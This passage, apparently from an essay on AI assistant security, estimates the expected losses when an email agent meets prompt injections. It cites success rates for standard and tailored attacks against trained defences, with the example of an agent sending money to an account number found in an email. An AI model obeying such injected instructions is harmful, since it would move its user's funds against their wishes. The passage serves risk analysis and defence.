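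The strength of this argument depends on what the agent can do. Suppose Ines receives five emails a year with injected instructions, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 1 per cent a year. If her agent can spend at most 100 euros, her expected loss is about one euro a year, which is a fair price for a useful assistant. If it can empty an account holding 20,000 euros, her expected loss is 200 euros a year. A bank with a million such customers would have to plan for about 10,000 successful attacks a year, though they might come all at once, after somebody found an email that worked.

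The 0.2 per cent is also the most favourable figure available. It comes from standard attacks, and He and colleagues suspect that the models' training already included attacks of this kind. Tailored attacks succeeded much more often against MetaSecAlign, and false data misled GPT-5.2 about half the time. Trained resistance is therefore a good reason to let an assistant summarise newsletters, sort mail or draft replies that a person will read, but it does little to justify letting one send money to an account number it found in an email.
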